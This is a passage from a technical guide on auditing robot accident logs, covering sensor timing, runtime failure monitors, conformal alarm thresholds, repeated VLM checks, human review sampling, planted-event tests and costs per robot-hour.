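A sensor's position affects which contacts it can detect. A wrist sensor measures forces on the hand and whatever it holds, so it would not register a forearm hitting a glass. Torque readings from the robot's joints could show the collision if it were hard enough. For a light glass, a microphone is probably the better choice, because the glass would push back only slightly on the arm but break loudly.

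An auditor can use a program to check each contact in the log for a matching jump in force or a sound. The program can also list every jump in force and loud noise that has no matching log entry and send that footage to a person. The second search is more valuable because it can reveal events missing from the log.

Both searches need the camera's clock to match the other sensors' clocks. A sensor that takes 120 readings a second, as in Qiao and colleagues' recordings, can time a contact to within about 0.01 seconds, but that precision doesn't help if the camera's clock is half a second off. An easy fix is to have the robot tap the table at the start and end of each recording. The taps appear in the video, sound and force data, so a program can use them to align all three.

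### Monitors that read the policy

A policy's own calculations can also show that an attempt is going wrong. A monitor that uses them produces a score that rises when failure seems likely, but no log entry. An auditor can compare the times of the monitor's alarms with the log to look for failures that the VLM left out.

*SAFE* (2025) uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. A small network, trained on successful and failed attempts, converts these features into a failure score. In simulation, a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one about 82% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step. But when Qiao and colleagues retrained one version of it to predict trouble in their contact tasks, its balanced accuracy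 fell from 0.72 on familiar tasks to 0.50 on new ones, no better than guessing.

Failed attempts are hard to collect and never cover every way to fail, so other monitors learn only from successes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, whose best version scores how unlikely the current images and robot state would be in a successful attempt. This can cause false alarms when a scene is unfamiliar but the policy can handle it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, which tries to avoid these false alarms by also checking the policy's planned actions. It raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and those actions are unusually uncertain. Across five tasks, two of them with real robots, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69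 for alarms based on FAIL-Detect's score.

Agia describes Sentinel, which combines a policy monitor with a VLM. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If a robot is going round a box, two consecutive plans might both pass it on the left, or one might go left and the next right. Sentinel samples many plans at each step, measures how much the overlapping parts disagree, and adds up the disagreement over the attempt. A high total indicates erratic behaviour.

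A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel uses a VLM to classify whether the robot is still making progress, based on the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled and doesn't matter for an audit.

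In simulated attempts that mostly failed through lack of progress, the consistency check caught 44% of the failures and the full system caught 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten failures and ten successes:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
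| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two parts evidently missed different failures, as two checks should. But even with ten out of ten caught, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

None of these monitors would reliably catch the broken glass in the kitchen, because the policy might have reached for the plate smoothly and with a consistent plan, in a scene much like its training data. The monitors also need access to the policy, which a manufacturer may refuse, and they can't assess a robot that a person is controlling remotely.

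### Setting an alarm threshold

All these monitors output a score, which must exceed a threshold to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a small set of successful attempts.

Suppose an engineer records 19 successful attempts, notes the highest score that each one reached, and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 values. If a new successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. In general:

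- Lowest false-alarm rate that *n* successful attempts can support = 1 / (*n* + 1)

Agia used only ten successes to calibrate Sentinel for the chair task, so the lowest rate this method could guarantee there was 1 in 11, or 9%. Some systems skip the correction for small samples, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which therefore treats its error rate as approximate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, as *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) points out, but an engineer has just one. With 19 successes in that set, there is about a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, double the intended rate.

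A bigger problem is that new surroundings, different operators or worn hardware can make an old threshold misleading, as *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns. Some thresholds vary over the attempt, because scores often start low and rise. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, since unfamiliar conditions can make the robot faster or slower, so that a varying threshold no longer matches its progress. However, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores for successful attempts stayed similar on new tasks, which suggests that its thresholds transfer.

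FIPER's results show how much the choice matters:

| Threshold | Both signals required: failures caught | Both signals required: false alarms | Either signal enough: failures caught | Either signal enough: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

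The guarantee doesn't cover the first row, which gave FIPER its best overall result. Römer and colleagues set the conformal thresholds to permit a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, but the actual rates were 16% and 13%, probably because some successful attempts took place under altered conditions. They also reused their training attempts for calibration, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee.

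Most importantly for an audit, a threshold based only on successful attempts limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed attempts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) proposes a calibration method that sets targets for both false alarms and early detection. If the data can't support a target, the method issues no threshold. Under changed conditions, its targets held in far more of the 14 test runs than those of two conformal methods. An auditor should prefer a system that reports when it has too little data to one that always produces a threshold.

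### Second opinions

The cheapest way to check a log is to run the same model again. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried this on footage from a robotic rubbish bin in a university café. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five timed logs of how a person reacted to the robot, and the researchers combined them in two ways. One was a vote that kept only behaviour mentioned in at least four logs. In the other, which they call self-critique, the model listed contradictions between the logs and checked each against the video.

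An expert judged 65 of 108 combined logs correct (60%) with either method, though not the same 65. The vote let through one invented behaviour and self-critique let through five, but self-critique sometimes kept a brief glance that the vote had removed. Simple arithmetic explains the trade-off. If the runs err independently, the chance that an event survives depends on the rule:

| Event | Kept if in at least 1 of 5 logs | At least 3 | At least 4 |
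|---|---|---|---|
| Real, detected in 80% of runs | 100% | 94% | 74% |
| Real, detected in 50% of runs | 97% | 50% | 19% |
| Invented, appears in 10% of runs | 41% | 1% | 0.05% |

A strict vote removes nearly all occasional false detections, but it also removes most of the events that the model has trouble detecting, such as brief contacts. An audit log could record the events that pass the vote as its main entries and list the rest for human review.

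Repeated runs don't err independently, however. If the model always mistakes a robot's arm for a person's, all five logs will contain the same mistake. Different models share errors too, because they learn from similar data and receive the same unclear frames. Three models that were each right 76% of the time and erred independently would reach 85% by majority vote, but the three-model vote in FailBench reached only 78%. A force sensor may therefore be a better check on contact than another VLM, because it doesn't depend on the camera's view.

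The instructions to a second model also matter. *RoboAuto* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes programs for a robot, including a test of whether each stage worked. If the task fails, a separate language-model session audits each stage using video from two cameras. Its prompt forbids it to read the first agent's measurements and describes that agent's verdicts as claims, not evidence. A robot reading, such as how wide the gripper is open, can't prove success by itself. The auditor must describe the events in order and give the times of the frames it used. Its verdict replaces the first agent's.

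One of its notes describes a plate that tipped onto its edge at 2.0 seconds and slipped out of the gripper. The robot's log supported this, since the fingertips had been 10.5 millimetres above the plate's rim. This is a useful template for an audit entry because a reader can check both the frames and the measurement.

RoboAuto's auditor is less independent than an accident audit requires. It receives the first agent's verdicts and the execution logs. It is also told that the task failed, so it can infer that at least one stage went wrong. It never reviews successful attempts, so it would not have checked the kitchen robot that delivered the plate but broke the glass. Adding the auditor, staged planning and experiments together raised the average success rate on five tasks from 5% to 19%, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the auditor.

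When reviewing an accident, the second model should judge the frames before it receives any logs or verdicts. A program can then compare the model's answer with the log and send any disagreement to a person.

### Letting the model hand over

A model can also decline to answer. Chowdhury and Au (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*, tested six VLMs on real robot attempts and proposed that a model pause and hand the task to a person when its confidence in succeeding is low. They conclude that a well-calibrated model can identify when it needs help.

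The café results are less encouraging. The system deferred its decision when the five logs disagreed too much about what the person wanted, or when self-critique couldn't resolve a contradiction. The expert considered 10 of the 22 deferrals from the vote and 5 of the 11 from self-critique appropriate, so more than half were unnecessary. That would be tolerable in an audit, where a needless deferral takes a reviewer a few seconds, but it shows that disagreement between runs is only a rough sign of difficulty.

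Abstention also can't help with an event that the model never detected, because the log has no entry to mark as uncertain. So the prompt should ask for a verdict on every window of footage, with "can't tell" as one of the options. Any report of the log's accuracy should include how many windows the model marked "can't tell", since a model can look very accurate by answering only the easy ones.

### What people should review

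Reviewers should start with the serious entries, the disagreements and the "can't tell" windows. They should check the timed entries as well as the summary, because the summary can be correct while the entries beneath it are false. Ideally, they watch the clip and write down what happened before reading the log, because a fluent description can influence what they think they saw. People also disagree, so two reviewers should judge some clips separately.

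This kind of review says nothing about the footage that the log didn't flag. Suppose a fleet records 48,000 minutes in a day, the log flags 8,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 600 real events there. They then watch 300 one-minute clips chosen at random from the other 40,000 minutes, which takes five hours, and find a missed event in three:

- Estimated missed events = 3 / 300 × 40,000 = 400
- Estimated recall = 600 / (600 + 400) = 60%

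Without the random sample, the company would know about 600 events but not that the log had probably missed hundreds more. The estimate is rough because three in 300 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%, which means 80 to 1,160 missed events and a recall between 88% and 34%. Combining the samples from several weeks would narrow the range.

Reviewers can also sample some footage more heavily, such as minutes when a person is near the robot or a policy monitor raises an alarm. They would then have to calculate the rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the footage. The sample must still include some ordinary minutes, or reviewers will not know about events in them.

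### Planting events

Before relying on a log, a company can test it by staging events at known times. A tester might have the robot knock over a plastic glass, drop a spoon or press against a padded dummy hand. The tester mixes these events into hours of ordinary work, records the time of each one, and hides the list from whoever runs the log. The test should also include harmless actions that look similar, such as an arm passing in front of a glass, to measure false alarms.

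The tester should score the results separately by severity. In this invented example, the overall result looks good:

| Severity | Example | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Arm presses on dummy hand | 60 | 6 | 10% | 19% |
| Minor | Spoon falls on the floor | 400 | 4 | 1% | 2.3% |
| All | | 460 | 10 | 2.2% | |

The log misses 2.2% of all events but 10% of serious ones. This pattern is plausible because logs tend to miss events that leave no trace. The company should set a maximum miss rate for each level of severity before the test and not average the rates across levels afterwards.

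The number of events needed follows from a short calculation. If the log misses a share *p* of events, the chance that it catches all *n* planted events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a miss rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

- *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives 299 events, and for 5% it gives 59. If the log misses one or two of the planted events, the test has to be larger to support the same conclusion:

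| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester must choose the number of events and the permitted misses in advance, because someone who keeps adding events until the log passes will eventually pass a bad log. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent and resemble those that will occur in use. Knocking over the same glass 299 times from the same angle mostly shows that the log can record that accident. Varying the object, lighting, camera view and robot position makes the result more useful, but the test will still leave out accidents that nobody thought of.

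At five minutes per event, 299 events would take about 25 hours to stage. That is reasonable for serious events before a company first relies on its logs. The company should keep the recordings so that it can test a new model, prompt or frame rate on them without staging the events again. It should compare the results event by event, since a new model that catches the same number of events may miss some that the old one caught. The recordings must stay private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

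A new camera, robot or site requires new test events, because old recordings show the old conditions. A company might stage 59 serious events after each such change and repeat the full test if the log misses any. Local data can also improve a monitor. When Qiao and colleagues tested their model on new tasks, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.62 without extra training to 0.76 after training on 25 attempts per task.

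### The cost per robot-hour

Prices vary widely between models, so this estimate uses round figures of $1 per million tokens the model reads, $5 per million it writes, and $30 an hour for a reviewer. The system samples five frames a second at 258 tokens each, in four-second windows that start every two seconds, and flags 20 entries an hour.

| Item | Amount per robot-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First pass over the footage | 9.3 million tokens read | $9.29 |
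| Log entries and verdicts | 180,000 tokens written | $0.90 |
| Five more looks at each flagged entry | 516,000 tokens read | $0.52 |
| Person checks flagged entries, 10 seconds each | 3.3 minutes | $1.67 |
| Person watches a random 2% of the footage | 1.2 minutes | $0.60 |
| Total | | $12.98 |

A person watching everything at normal speed would cost $30. Using 70 tokens per frame lowers the total to about $6 but makes small objects harder to see. With a model ten times as expensive, the total rises to about $109, which is more than the person would cost. Real prices can be higher. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for continuous monitoring with Claude Opus 4.7 works out at up to $500 an hour. The table leaves out the cost of storage, extra sensors and planted-event tests.

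The first pass accounts for most of the cost, so the best way to save money is to send the model less footage. Bu and colleagues used a small program to detect when someone glanced at the robot or came close to it, and ran the VLM only then. This cut calls from 487 to 129. But the program failed to pick out the main person in 4 of 30 encounters, and the VLM can't describe footage it doesn't receive. A company that filters its footage this way should draw part of its random sample from the footage the filter left out.
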